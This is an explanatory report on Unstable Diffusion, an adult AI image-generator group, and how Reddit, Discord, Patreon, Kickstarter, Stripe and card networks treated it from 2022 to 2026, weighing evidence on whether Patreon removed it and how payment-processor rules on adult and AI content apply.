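# Unstable Diffusion's dealings with Patreon and other payment and hosting platforms

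## What was Unstable Diffusion, and which companies did it depend on?

Unstable Diffusion is a group that makes image generators for adult content, usually labeled NSFW ("not safe for work") online. It started in August 2022 as a forum on Reddit and moved to Discord, a chat service where communities run their own servers. Its chief executive is Arman Chaudhry. The group started with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, which the company Stability AI released openly that same month. It aimed to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen images, so that it would draw naked bodies and sex more convincingly.

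The group relied mostly on services owned by other companies. Its members met and traded pictures on Reddit and then Discord. Patreon, a membership platform, collected monthly payments from supporters and passed them on. Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, offered a way to raise a large sum for a single large project. The fundraising sites in turn relied on payment processors, companies such as Stripe that handle card payments for websites, and the processors relied on card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. By the end of December 2022, Reddit had banned the group's forum and Kickstarter had stopped its campaign. People often say that Patreon dropped the group at about the same time, but there is little evidence for that.

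### An open model and a banned forum

A group like this could not have formed around DALL-E 2, then the best-known image generator, which OpenAI announced in April 2022 and kept on its own servers. The MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew write in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that OpenAI removed offensive pictures from the training data, filtered prompts for explicit content and famous names, and suspended users who kept submitting such prompts. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive images.

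Stable Diffusion was different because people could download it. Stability AI supplied a safety classifier, a second program that checks finished images, but users could switch it off. The company also planned to vet applicants before the release on 22 August, but the plan failed when someone leaked the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) a few days early. After that, anyone with a suitable computer could run the model unfiltered or retrain it.

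Retraining on a large set of pictures can teach the model to draw anatomy better in general. A very small set can teach it to depict one person, and Casper and colleagues point to tools that need only three to five photographs of a subject. These uses are hard to separate because someone who wants a pornographic image of an ex-partner or an actress needs much the same software as someone who wants an image of nobody in particular.

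Within days of the model's release, Reddit banned r/unstablediffusion, r/stablediffusionnsfw and r/porndiffusion, citing its rule against non-consensual intimate media, meaning sexual images of people who have not agreed to them. The group had formed only that month, so its Reddit forum lasted a few weeks at most.

NCOSE (2023), a group that campaigns against pornography, quotes the version of Reddit's rule in force from March 2022, which also covered faked and "lookalike" images. The rule was less clear about images of invented people until the summer of 2023, when Reddit added a sentence on AI. Hypertext, a technology news site, reported that the new wording exempts AI-generated sexual media showing fictional people, while Reddit's administrators confirmed that such content breaks the rules if it shows "a real, identifiable person". By that standard, a forum devoted strictly to imaginary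 people could have stayed up. The three forums of August 2022 probably were not so strict, given how many fake celebrity nudes people were making that week, but Reddit's stated objection was to the lack of consent, not to AI pornography as such.

The group presented itself on Discord as having learned the lesson. An administrator told TechCrunch that the server was an "ethical" space with limits on requests for named individuals. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* repeated the claim in December. The administrator was not a neutral source, and the claim does not show how well the moderators enforced those limits.

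### Monthly income, and the companies behind a card payment

Generating images for thousands of people meant paying for rented computers every month, and Patreon gave Unstable Diffusion a monthly income. When TechCrunch profiled the group in November 2022, its Patreon page had tiers at $3, $10 and $25 a month and was bringing in over $2,500 a month from several hundred donors. The group said it spent the money on server costs and development. These figures suggest that the average donation was below $10 and that many donors paid $3.

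A payment through Patreon involves more companies than the supporter sees. When a supporter pledges $10 by card, Patreon passes the payment to a processor, such as PayPal. PayPal describes the next steps for its own transactions. It sends the details to a partner bank, the bank sends them to the card network, and the network routes them to the bank that issued the supporter's card, which approves or refuses the payment. If that bank approves, the money comes back to Patreon, which keeps a commission and pays the creator.

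Each company in that line has a contract with the next that sets rules. PayPal tells its customers that it cannot support activities the card networks prohibit, and that it may support certain others only with prior approval. A processor that ignored the network's rules would risk losing access to the network and every customer who pays by card. So it imposes those rules on the websites it serves, and a website like Patreon imposes them on its creators. Unstable Diffusion could therefore fall under Visa's and Mastercard's rules without dealing with either company directly.

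In 2018 Patreon suspended a number of adult creators' pages. Vice's *Patreon Is Suspending Adult Content Creators Because of Its Payment Partners* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company was reviewing more pages "due to requirements from our payment partners", though its own guidelines had not changed. Those partners included Stripe and PayPal. One of the suspended pages belonged to Four Chambers, an erotic film collective, whose co-founder Vex Ashley wrote that the page was "my whole income".

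Three years later the pressure came from Mastercard. Patreon's *Fall 2021 creator policy engagement update* (2021) told adult creators that Mastercard would require a government-issued identity document proving their age, and records showing that any real people in their work were adults who had consented to both its making and its distribution. The update also said that Patreon had no plans to ban adult content, but it did not present the new checks as optional. The reason, according to Patreon's *Age Verification* page, is that the company relies on the card companies' infrastructure to accept pledges.

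Mastercard wrote those conditions with filmed and photographed performers in mind. An image generator has no performers who could sign a form, and the 2021 notice doesn't address this case. Patreon's *Mid-year 2024 developments from the Policy Team* (2024) attributes the company's 2024 ban on tools for making explicit AI images to updated card network guidelines. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the image-sharing site Tensor.Art later restricted pornographic models under similar pressure from processors.

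The networks are cautious partly for financial reasons. Customers dispute charges for pornography more often than most, sometimes because someone else in the household has seen the statement, and each dispute takes the banks, the processor and the network time to investigate. Fortune (2021), covering the subscription site OnlyFans, reported that specialist processors charge adult businesses fees of up to 14.5 percent. At the top rate, Unstable Diffusion would have paid about $360 of the $2,500 it was raising each month. A general-purpose platform that accepted adult creators, as Patreon did, spared them these fees as well as giving them a convenient web page.

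The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, sees the arrangement as discriminatory as well as prudent. In a complaint about Mastercard's adult-content policy, ACLU (2023) cites surveys in which more than half of the sex workers who responded reported a bad experience with a financial institution. In one survey, one in six had lost access to a credit card or been unable to get one. These figures concern individuals, so they apply only loosely to a software group, but they show how readily financial companies turn this kind of customer away.

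### The Kickstarter campaign

Most of the cost of training a new model comes at once, unlike the cost of running an existing one. The group also had a reason to hurry. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reported at the end of November that version 2 of Stable Diffusion had made adult images harder to produce. Anyone who had counted on Stability AI to keep improving the base model for this purpose now had to pay for that work themselves.

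On 9 December 2022 the group opened a Kickstarter campaign with a goal of $25,000. On the campaign page, it complained of a "heavily neutered version" of an earlier open model and promised art without "the limiting rules of corporate AI companies". Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project* observed that the careful wording left readers to infer the pornography. The group wrote more openly about how it would use the $25,000, which would pay for training on 75 million images: about 25 million of anime and cosplay, 25 million photographs, and 25 million artistic images from ArtStation, DeviantArt and Behance, three sites where illustrators post their work. The group also said it would keep all children out of its datasets.

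Artists objected almost at once. On 10 December, the artist Karla Ortiz publicly asked Kickstarter why it was hosting a project whose premise was "potentially non consensual" pornography and whose selling point, as Ortiz saw it, was stealing from the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Game World Observer (2022), which reproduced the post, reported that other critics also objected to the risk to people who might appear in the pictures and to the use of artists' work to train the model. Artists were already protesting against AI images on ArtStation at the time.

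Even so, the campaign had raised $56,177 from 867 people by 21 December, according to CBR. This was more than twice its goal and averaged about $65 per backer. Kickstarter suspended the campaign the same day.

Kickstarter's chief executive, Everette Taylor, published a statement at the same time. In Kickstarter's *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, Taylor set out two tests that the company was considering for AI projects:

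- Whether a project copies or mimics an artist's work. This went beyond plain copyright claims to images in a model's training data "without the knowledge, attribution, or consent of creators".
- Whether it exploits a particular community or puts anyone at risk of harm. Here Kickstarter would look at the intention behind a project, sometimes beyond its stated purpose.

The campaign would probably have failed Taylor's tests. A group with a $25,000 budget could hardly have asked permission for 25 million portfolio images, and the test that looks beyond a project's stated purpose seems especially relevant because the campaign page never quite says what the product is for. Kotaku read the mention of harm as a response to criticism of the project, but Taylor did not name Unstable Diffusion and said the tests were under consideration by a company that did not "have all the answers". Kickstarter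 had no AI policy that December. Its first took effect on 29 August 2023, and Kickstarter's *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023) refers to the December statement only as "initial reflections".

The formal notice was even less informative. In *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, a thread on a role-playing games forum, darjr posted the copy sent to someone who had pledged $30. In it, Kickstarter's Trust and Safety team wrote that it suspends projects only on strong evidence that they misrepresent themselves or break "the letter or spirit" of the rules, and that it may also do so over an intellectual property dispute. The team did not tell the backer which of these applied and, as a matter of policy, would not comment further. The reasons most often given for the suspension, artists' rights and potential harm, are therefore a reasonable inference from Taylor's statement and its timing. Neither that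 statement nor the notice mentions payment partners, so it is hard to count the suspension as a case of pressure from the card networks.

The group received none of the $56,177 pledged. Kickstarter charges backers only if a campaign meets its goal and runs to its end, and this one had met its goal but had not finished. Kickstarter automatically cancelled the backer's $30 pledge and said in its notice that the backer would not be charged. Kotaku's report that all backers got refunds is not quite right, because they had never been charged.

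That was a large loss compared with the group's Patreon income. At $2,500 a month, the Patreon page would have taken about 22 months to bring in the same amount before fees, and ten months to reach even the original goal. The group would also have had to put all of that income toward training, but it was already spending it on servers.

The group replied the same evening, calling the suspension a "capitulation to a loud subset of artists" and describing its opponents as a well-funded lobby that wanted to make all AI art illegal. It did not respond to the complaint about non-consensual pornography. It said supporters could now contribute through its own website.

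## Did Patreon remove the group, and under which rule?

Patreon probably did not remove Unstable Diffusion permanently, and it may never have acted against the group. The only evidence for a removal is one headline from January 2023. Several later writers describe the Patreon page as still running, one as recently as April 2026, though none is a strong source. A removal in 2022 would also fit poorly with Patreon's written rules, which did not ban AI porn generators until March 2024.

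### One headline and a message about false reports

Ground News, a site that collects headlines from many news outlets, has a January 2023 headline containing the words "booted from Kickstarter, Patreon". The article itself has not been found, so there is no way to check whether the reporter asked Patreon, heard from the group, or repeated what other people said. Editors often write headlines, and they sometimes simplify a story more than the reporter would.

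A message from Chaudhry a few weeks earlier could explain such a mistake. In December 2022 TechCrunch quoted Chaudhry as alleging that people had sent false reports about the group to Kickstarter, Patreon and Discord, but the quoted text did not claim that Patreon had acted on them. A hurried reader who knew about the Kickstarter suspension could easily have assumed that Patreon had also suspended the group. But that reader would have had just as much reason to include Discord, and the headline mentions only Kickstarter and Patreon, so its writer may have known something about Patreon in particular.

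The group's public statement of 21 December, which Kotaku printed, does not mention Patreon. The group was complaining loudly that evening about Kickstarter cutting it off, and it would probably have named Patreon too if Patreon had done the same. It sent supporters to its new website instead of its Patreon page, which seems a little odd if the page was working, but this may be because monthly memberships would have been a slow way to replace the lost Kickstarter money. Patreon could still have removed the group in the weeks after the statement.

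No removal notice from Patreon or announcement of a removal by the group has surfaced. If Patreon had closed the page, several hundred paying supporters would presumably have noticed, and I would expect at least one screenshot. Kickstarter's suspension notice became public because darjr posted one backer's copy on a games forum.

### Signs that the page stayed up

The later accounts all suggest that the group had a working Patreon page, but they need to be read with care. *Stable Diffusion vs Unstable Diffusion*, an undated article by a student intern on the Linux website It's FOSS, describes the project as "running purely on their Patreon donations". The article discusses the licence for Stable Diffusion 3, so it dates from 2024 or later. The claim is not literally true, because the same article lists three paid plans on the group's own website. The author may have taken it from coverage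 in 2022, when it was closer to the truth.

*Unstable Diffusion AI*, published by the payment services company Plisio, lists the Patreon page as opened on 13 September 2022 and still active. It cites April 2026 figures from Graphtreon, a site that tracks Patreon pages, of 149 paying patrons and about $1,998 a month. That is 20 percent below the page's income in late 2022. If these figures are right, the page has fewer patrons than it did then, but they pay more on average, about $13 each compared with less than $10 in 2022.

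Plisio makes mistakes elsewhere, such as attributing the Kickstarter suspension to new AI content guidelines that did not exist yet. Its account of Patreon is still some evidence against a removal. Plisio was writing for customers who worry about losing their payment provider, so it had a reason to mention a removal by Patreon, yet it describes the group as falling back on Patreon after Kickstarter suspended the campaign.

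According to Plisio, the tracker Graphtreon ranks the page 336th in "Adult Writing", an odd category for a group that makes pictures. The group may have chosen the category itself, or Plisio may have found somebody else's page. Plisio warns that people use the name Unstable Diffusion loosely, including for software by unrelated developers.

PromptLayer's *Unstable Diffusion*, another company blog, is weak evidence that Patreon did not remove the group. Its November 2025 funding timeline runs from the Patreon income to the Kickstarter suspension to direct fundraising in mid-2023 and mentions no removal by Patreon, but a writer summarising old news coverage could easily have missed one.

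A few explanations could account for both the headline and a page that was live years later. Patreon may have suspended the page around the turn of the year and restored it after an appeal. The group may have lost the page and opened another under a different name or category. Or the headline may have been wrong. A replacement page fits the evidence least well, because it would have opened later than September 2022, assuming that Plisio's date belongs to the page now online. The other two explanations are about equally likely. Patreon's procedures allowed for a short suspension, while the absence of any notice or complaint favours a mistaken headline.

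### What Discord did

Discord appears to have left the group alone. The only hint otherwise is in *Unstable Diffusion*, where Gupta (2022) called the server "short-lived (?)" on 14 November. The question mark is Gupta's, and Gupta had studied discussions on Reddit, not the server itself. On 17 November, TechCrunch profiled the server, which had about 50,000 members. By Plisio's count, membership passed 97,000 within the next six weeks, which would be after the Kickstarter suspension.

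Later signs are consistent with this. In mid-January, Mister Thief-117 was still maintaining the *Unofficial Unstable Diffusion Beginner's Guide* (2023) for new members of the server. In September, Dataconomy's *What is Unstable Diffusion* (2023) told readers to log in to the group's website with a Discord or Google account. That proves only that Discord still let the website use its log-in service, but Discord would have had good reason to withdraw the service if it had expelled the group. Plisio describes the server as open in 2026.

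Discord had no obvious reason to act under its own rules. Discord's *Community Guidelines* (2023), in force from that March, allow sexually explicit material in channels restricted to adults and forbid sexual content about other people without their knowledge and consent. A server that kept to invented people could comply with both rules. Discord also bans making false reports and asking a group of users to report the same content. If Chaudhry's allegation was accurate, and if the same wording applied the previous December, the people sending the reports were breaking Discord's rules.

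### Patreon's rules in December 2022

The closest full text of Patreon's rules is a copy of its *Community Guidelines* that a website tracking terms of service saved on 14 December 2020, two years before the supposed removal. Patreon then banned pornography but defined it narrowly, as "real people engaging in sexual acts" on camera. It allowed nudity "of both real and fictional subjects" as long as creators kept it behind the paywall.

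By that definition, a generated picture of two invented people having sex was not pornography, because it involved no real people and no camera. The group could have posted such pictures for its patrons, though not on the public part of its page.

Fakes of real people were riskier. Patreon had no specific rule against non-consensual intimate imagery until May 2023, when *New policy updates, shaped by your input* (2023) announced one. Patreon said it had never tolerated such images and had removed them under other policies, so a moderator could have acted against celebrity fakes in 2022. During the consultation, creators asked Patreon to confirm that the new rule did not cover digitally generated people. Patreon replied that it had designed the rule for real victims, such as people filmed by hidden cameras.

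The 2020 guidelines applied to anything creators funded through Patreon, as well as to images on their pages. Patreon warned creators that it "may be held accountable for what you do with those funds." It could also look at where a page linked to and where its visitors came from. The group mainly ran software elsewhere and spent its patrons' money largely on servers, so Patreon could have judged it by what its members generated on Discord, even if its Patreon page broke no rules.

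Some of Patreon's bans applied to drawn and animated works too. The company had "zero tolerance" for works that glorified rape, bestiality or the sexual exploitation of children, and barred "fringe" fetishes such as incest. The group would have struggled to keep all of that out, because tens of thousands of members were typing their own prompts. These rules seem to me the most likely written grounds for any action Patreon may have taken in 2022, but they would have applied to particular images, not to the idea of an AI porn generator.

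Patreon told creators not to post works that infringed other people's intellectual property. Artists might have preferred a copyright complaint, but the rule does not clearly cover the use of their pictures for training, which was the main objection of those who opposed the Kickstarter campaign.

An older rule would have given Patreon stronger grounds to remove the group. *Patreon is cracking down on NSFW content*, on Polycount, quoted wording from 2017 that barred creators from raising funds to produce pornographic material, with "maintaining a website" as one example. Raising money for a porn generator's servers is close to that. The clause does not appear in the 2020 Community Guidelines, but it may have survived in the separate Benefit Guidelines they refer to. Even if it did, the narrow definition of pornography would probably have exempted the group again.

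There is no sign that Patreon changed its wording in a way that affected AI between December 2020 and December 2022. Patreon's *From clearer language to creator advocacy* (2023) reviews the changes made in 2022. They include a new section on violent and graphic content, clearer language on hate speech and more detail on age checks, but nothing on AI or the definition of pornography. The review does not cover 2021, but Patreon described the rules it added in August 2023 as its first on AI.

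Patreon's procedures also made a sudden, permanent removal less likely. Under the 2020 guidelines, its staff reviewed each report and contacted the creator if they found a violation. They normally began by explaining how to fix the problem, reserved suspension for more serious or deliberate violations, and gave every creator a chance to appeal. In 2022 Patreon changed its approach again so that it would less often suspend a whole page over a single moderation decision. False reports could still have led to a temporary suspension if a reviewer believed them.

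Patreon suspended adult creators in 2018 without introducing a new rule. It could have done the same to Unstable Diffusion in 2022, but there is no evidence that it did.

### The AI rules that came later

In May 2023, months after the headline, Patreon was still drafting its AI rules and asking creators for their views. More than 3,300 responded. Patreon published the results that August in *A mid-year update from our Policy team* (2023). The company banned lifelike AI-generated pornography and extended its ban on sexualised depictions of minors to AI images. It also banned deepfakes (convincing fakes of real people) that showed someone in a sexual situation they had not been part of.

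Patreon said it had "clarified" that it did not allow human pornography, regardless of how it was made. If its moderators had held that view all along, they might have removed photorealistic AI images in 2022 despite the older wording about cameras. After August 2023, the rules clearly barred the group from posting photorealistic sex scenes on Patreon, even of imaginary people, but still allowed anime scenes. The announcement covered images but did not mention the software that makes them.

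Patreon closed that gap in March 2024. It explained in July that, since then, it could not support AI "generators, tools, or software focused on the creation of sexually explicit imagery". The rule applies whether the pictures look like photographs or cartoons, and whether or not anyone posts them on Patreon. Because it covers only tools "focused" on such imagery, the rule exempts general-purpose image generators that can also produce nudity, but not Unstable Diffusion, which exists to make adult images.

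This is the rule that most obviously applies to the group, but Patreon adopted it fifteen months after the Kickstarter suspension, so it can't explain the events of 2022. Patreon also wrote that the card networks' new guidelines left it "no longer able" to support such tools, which implies that it could support them before.

Patreon changed its rules for images again in September 2024. Its *Mid-year 2024 policy updates, shaped by your feedback* required hyperrealistic people in AI-generated adult works to be real humans who had documented their consent. This excluded lifelike invented people, who cannot consent, but illustrated and animated works could still show invented people. Reddit's 2023 rule exempts fictional people.

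Patreon has a help page for creators who are unsure whether a picture counts as hyperrealistic or as an illustration. Skin pores, individual eyelashes, lifelike shadows and consistent human anatomy count towards hyperrealism, while visible brush strokes and exaggerated features count towards illustration. The group's current models produce both kinds of picture. According to Plisio, Izanagi draws anime and Pan draws furry characters (animals with human traits), and Patreon could accept adult pictures in either style if they met its other rules. Echo makes photorealistic portraits, and adult images of invented people from that model would break the rule.

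Patreon widened its rules on abuse in March 2026. Patreon's *Q4 2025 policy updates, now finalized with your input* (2026) defines "synthetic" non-consensual intimate imagery as AI images that make it look as if a real person took part in a sexual situation that never happened. The ban on such images also covers tools designed to make them, including "nudifier" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Unstable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions and says it rejects requests for non-consensual images, so it is not clearly a tool of that kind. A user who got past its limits would break the rule on images. The 2024 ban on porn generators is a more serious obstacle for the group.

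### Why a live page would need explaining

If the Graphtreon figures belong to the group, it was collecting money through Patreon in April 2026, two years after Patreon stopped supporting tools like the group's. Patreon may have accepted that the page supports a community or illustrated artwork, and not the generator, which would make the "Adult Writing" category slightly more sensible. But the group would need to keep its spending on the community or artwork separate from its spending on the generator. A new page description would not be enough if Patreon still looks at what creators do with their money elsewhere.

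Patreon may also have overlooked the group or not got round to enforcing the rule. It gave creators of hyperrealistic AI works time to change their pages or leave, and planned to start contacting them only in early 2025. Some creators also hide what they are selling. 404 Media's *How Makers of Nonconsensual AI Porn Make a Living on Patreon* found accounts that looked harmless on Patreon while advertising thousands of non-consensual images on the messaging app Telegram. One account owner earned enough from subscriptions to quit a day job. There is no evidence that Unstable Diffusion did anything similar, but the case shows that a page can make good money on Patreon even if the company hasn't approved what it sells.

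## How did the group raise money afterwards, and why could it still take cards?

After the Kickstarter suspension, Unstable Diffusion collected donations on its own website and later sold monthly subscriptions to an image generator there. Stripe handled the donations, although it has long refused to serve pornography businesses. The most likely explanation is that Stripe enforced this policy inconsistently, because it also took payments for other AI porn sites in 2023 and early 2024 while turning away sex workers. There is no sign that Stripe ever dropped the group. It is unclear which company processes the group's subscriptions today.

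### Donations, and a campaign that may never have opened

The donation page had brought in over $15,000 by 22 December 2022, the day after the suspension. In January, Business Insider's *An AI porn lobby group had its fundraising campaign booted off Kickstarter* quoted Chaudhry as saying the group had raised $30,000 in "pre-donations" and would launch a new campaign on 10 January. The $30,000 was more than the original Kickstarter goal but only about half of what backers had pledged.

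Chaudhry did not explain what a pre-donation was. Plisio puts the group's total direct donations at about $26,000, which would make sense if some of the $30,000 was pledged but never paid. Card fees are too small to explain the difference. Stripe's standard rate was 2.9 percent plus 30 cents per payment, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. If donors gave $65 each, like the average Kickstarter backer, the fees on $30,000 would have been about $1,000.

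No report of the January campaign has turned up, and neither Plisio's nor PromptLayer's funding history lists it. The group may have dropped the plan or run the campaign on its own site, where outsiders could hardly have told it apart from the existing donation page.

Chaudhry promised supporters new models and a fight against artists who, by Chaudhry's account, had raised over $150,000 on GoFundMe to lobby governments against AI art. Donors on the group's own site lacked the protection that Kickstarter gives backers when a campaign fails.

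### A website with monthly plans

The group's web app has a free tier and three paid plans. Plisio and It's FOSS listed the same prices about two years apart, so the group probably hasn't changed them. The table shows how many subscribers each plan would need to match the $2,500 a month that Patreon brought in during late 2022, before costs.

| Plan | Price per month | What it includes | Subscribers needed for $2,500 |
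|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $14.99 | 150 credits a day and 1,000 fast credits a month, no commercial use | 167 |
| Premium | $29.99 | Unlimited images, 3,000 fast credits, commercial use | 84 |
| Pro | $59.99 | Unlimited images, 6,000 fast credits, commercial use, and no training on the user's data | 42 |

Fast credits speed up generation. Even the cheapest plan costs more than the $10 middle tier on the old Patreon page, so the site could match the Patreon income with fewer paying users than the several hundred people who donated there.

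To keep $2,500 after fees, the group would need 176 Basic subscribers at Stripe's standard rate, or 196 at the specialist processors' top rate of 14.5 percent. The group could survive that increase, so losing Stripe would not necessarily shut it down if a specialist processor accepted it.

Computing is a much bigger cost. Chaudhry said in 2023 that the group was generating more than 500,000 images a day, or about 15 million a month. An income of $2,500 a month would leave a sixtieth of a cent per image. According to Plisio, the site's default model takes six to eight seconds to make an image. At that speed, if each graphics card makes one image at a time, 500,000 images a day would need about 40 cards running around the clock. If Chaudhry's figure was accurate, the group must have been earning far more than it had on Patreon or using outside funding. It has not disclosed its subscription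 income.

It's FOSS adds that a lot of the money goes on Discord and giveaways to attract users, but gives no amounts. The group saved on some labour because volunteers from its Discord server helped assemble the training pictures. Plisio reports that the site's models were trained on more than 30 million adult images, well short of the 75 million pictures of all kinds in the Kickstarter plan.

Plisio's 2026 description of the site is the best recent one. It lists the three plans as on sale and the Stripe donations as active, but it doesn't name a processor for the subscriptions. Plisio sells cryptocurrency payment services and is not a strong source on the group's banking arrangements. A donation button that used Stripe in 2022 is also poor evidence that Stripe handles subscriptions now.

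### The same processor without Kickstarter in between

After moving its fundraising to its own website, the group no longer answered to Kickstarter's staff, but it still used Kickstarter's payment processor, Stripe. Lyon (2016), in *Why some businesses aren’t allowed*, a post on Stripe's blog, named Kickstarter as a Stripe customer. Patreon also used Stripe. The group began collecting money through Stripe directly in the same week that it lost its Kickstarter campaign.

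The group also still depended on the banks and card networks behind Stripe. Lyon compared this dependence to what programmers call a leaky abstraction, a simple tool whose hidden workings cause trouble for its user. A website's owners can add Stripe without knowing anything about banks, until a bank objects to what they sell.

Lyon put pornography under "brand risk", meaning that banks and card networks did not want the public to associate them with it. Stripe disliked enforcing this category and called some of the limits "outdated and overly moralizing", but it had little power to change them. Lyon said Stripe spent a month seeking approval for OMGYes, a sex education site that had worked with researchers at Indiana University and the Kinsey Institute. Stripe's financial partners refused because the tutorials were explicit. Unstable Diffusion would have had a much weaker case with the same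 partners.

The donations also posed a financial risk to Stripe. If a business takes money for something it never delivers, customers can ask their banks to reverse the payments, and Stripe has to cover the loss if the business can't. Lyon gave pre-order campaigns as an example. Raising money for a model the group had not yet trained looked a lot like a pre-order campaign, though donors have less reason to complain than customers who ordered a product.

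The group could have avoided the card networks by taking cryptocurrency or direct bank transfers. But that would have meant more work for each supporter, and many people will not set up a crypto wallet to spend $14.99.

### Stripe's ban, and the AI sites it served anyway

Stripe barred pornography before its rules mentioned AI. In September 2023, its list of prohibited businesses covered "imagery and other media" showing nudity or explicit sexual acts, 404 Media reported. That description fits generated pictures as well as photographs. In late January 2024, Stripe added a line extending its ban on adult content and services to AI-generated content, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. The line was still there on 1 October 2026, when ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, saved a copy.

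Stripe now tells sellers, in the FAQ for its *Prohibited and Restricted Businesses List*, that it can't work with adult businesses even where their products are legal, citing its partners' requirements and its own exposure to risk. People who sell their own work on their own websites need no advance approval, but the ban still applies to them and Stripe monitors their accounts.

In December 2022 the group could have argued that it was not selling pornography, because donors were paying to train a model and received no pictures in return. That argument does not work for the subscriptions, which buy the pictures themselves. The donations may have had a different problem, because Stripe now restricts accounts for "crowdfunding without approval", and that rule could cover a group that collects money from the public for a future project. Stripe may not have applied the same wording in 2022.

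Stripe reviews every account when a business activates it, so a person or an automated check presumably approved this one. The group's language may have helped. It referred to "new artistic AI systems" in its statement after the suspension, and its Kickstarter page had been similarly vague. A reviewer who saw only such descriptions would have had little reason to object. This explanation is a guess, and Stripe's policy is not to comment on its customers.

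Stripe is more likely to have overlooked the group, or taken no interest in it, than to have made a special arrangement, because it also handled payments for similar sites. In September 2023 404 Media found that Stripe was processing payments for Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and for Mage.Space, which let only subscribers paying $4 or $15 a month generate sexual pictures. Stripe would have earned about 74 cents on each $15 subscription. Mage.Space's terms banned non-consensual images, but the reporter easily found sexual pictures of celebrities by searching for their names.

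Human performers had a harder time. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in the coalition's survey reported being banned by Stripe. He thought the policy affected even more people, since most sex workers don't bother to apply.

The new wording in 2024 did not end this. Around the time Stripe added its line about AI, it cut off WishTender, a gift-list site popular with sex workers that banned nudity and adult words, but 404 Media reported that it was still serving Civitai and Mage.Space. So when Stripe changed its list, it did not necessarily check its existing customers and remove those that broke the rules.

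404 Media's two articles about Stripe show that a site like the group's could keep a Stripe account for a long time. Neither article names Unstable Diffusion, so they are not evidence about the group's own account after December 2022.

### How Civitai lost its card payments

This kind of tolerance can end quickly. Civitai lost two suppliers in about a year and a half, and the payment company was much harder to replace than the other.

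The first was OctoML, which generated Civitai's images on rented Amazon servers. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that people inside OctoML thought some of those images "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that OctoML added a filter so strict that it blocked the prompt "woman nude", and then stopped working with Civitai. Civitai had announced a possible replacement by the morning after the filter appeared.

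In May 2025 Civitai's card processor also decided to drop the site, even though Civitai had changed its policies earlier that month to satisfy the processor. Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they would soon be unable to pay by card for memberships or for Buzz, the site's currency for generating images. The processor then left a day early, "without warning". Civitai blamed payment companies that treat AI sites with adult content as high risk "even when it's legal and moderated".

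Civitai did not name the processor. It was probably not Stripe, because Civitai had announced the previous August, in *Paddle* (2024), that it was moving to another payment company, Paddle. Readers may assume it was Stripe because the best-known reporting on Civitai's payments is about that company.

Civitai survived. It sold annual memberships before the deadline, promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers, and told users it had "months of runway". In October, Civitai (2025) announced that Civitai Green, its site for non-adult images, was now a separate platform with card payments. Unstable Diffusion would find it hard to do the same because adult images are its main product. A small group also might not have months of savings, and its monthly subscriptions would lapse if it could no longer charge cards.

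### Kickstarter gives in to Stripe, then changes its mind

Kickstarter's dependence on Stripe became much more visible in 2026. On 12 May, Kickstarter published detailed rules against adult content, which Graphic Policy's *Kickstarter Attacks Adult Comics While Updating its Rules* reproduced in full. The rules banned drawings of nudity and of implied sex acts, some pictures of people in lingerie, and any project that "enables distribution of pornographic content". The last of these bans would surely have applied to Unstable Diffusion.

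Comic creators were affected first. Bleeding Cool's *Kickstarter Starts Suspending Crowdfunders Over Content, Blames Stripe* reported that Kickstarter suspended Luis Torres's campaign for the comic *Pyro Vixen* with 17 days left, after 198 people had pledged $10,592. Kickstarter told Torres that Stripe had found adult content in the project and that the campaign could not resume.

Kickstarter withdrew the rules about a week after publishing them. It explained in *An Apology* that Stripe's requirements were the main reason it had changed its rules. Over the previous months, Stripe had suspended a growing number of campaigns that Kickstarter had already approved, sometimes weeks after they opened. Kickstarter had hoped to spare creators these suspensions by bringing its own rules closer to Stripe's.

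Kickstarter went back to its shorter rule against pornography and illegal content, but it warned creators that Stripe could still suspend a campaign before, during or after its run. It promised to argue their case but said it couldn't guarantee the result. The reversal wouldn't help an AI porn generator, because the restored rule still bans pornography.

The episode shows that a Kickstarter project has to satisfy both Kickstarter and Stripe. Once the group moved to its own website, it had to satisfy only Stripe, which seems to have been less attentive at the time. The episode doesn't show that Stripe was behind the 2022 suspension.

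### Should payment companies refuse adult content?

People who want payment companies to do more usually cite abuse first. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why Visa, Mastercard and PayPal "support and profit from" services that produce sexual images of people without their consent. A victim may never find out who made a picture, and the site that generated it may be abroad or indifferent, but its card payments are easier to stop. Financial companies also have a legal duty to watch for money laundering and other crimes, so they can't ignore what their customers sell.

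Civitai's case supports this argument. In May 2025, the site banned all content showing real people. It told users that specialist payment companies required the ban before they would continue talks. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* described the ban as a serious setback for makers of non-consensual porn. Journalists had been exposing the problem on Civitai since 2023, and the site had responded with narrower measures, such as blocking certain celebrities' names in sexual prompts.

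Opponents object to private companies deciding which lawful works people can sell. The comics publisher Pat Shand told Bleeding Cool that creators should not "be censored at the whim of a payment processor", and suggested an age check instead. The effects go well beyond AI, as in 2025, when the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed thousands of adult games after a campaign aimed at payment companies. During the confusion, a Stripe support worker wrongly told a journalist that the company had restricted LGBTQ+ content, according to National Technology News' *Stripe apologises over staff saying LGBTQ+ purchases were banned*. Stripe corrected the mistake, but a shop owner who had heard the claim might already have removed products.

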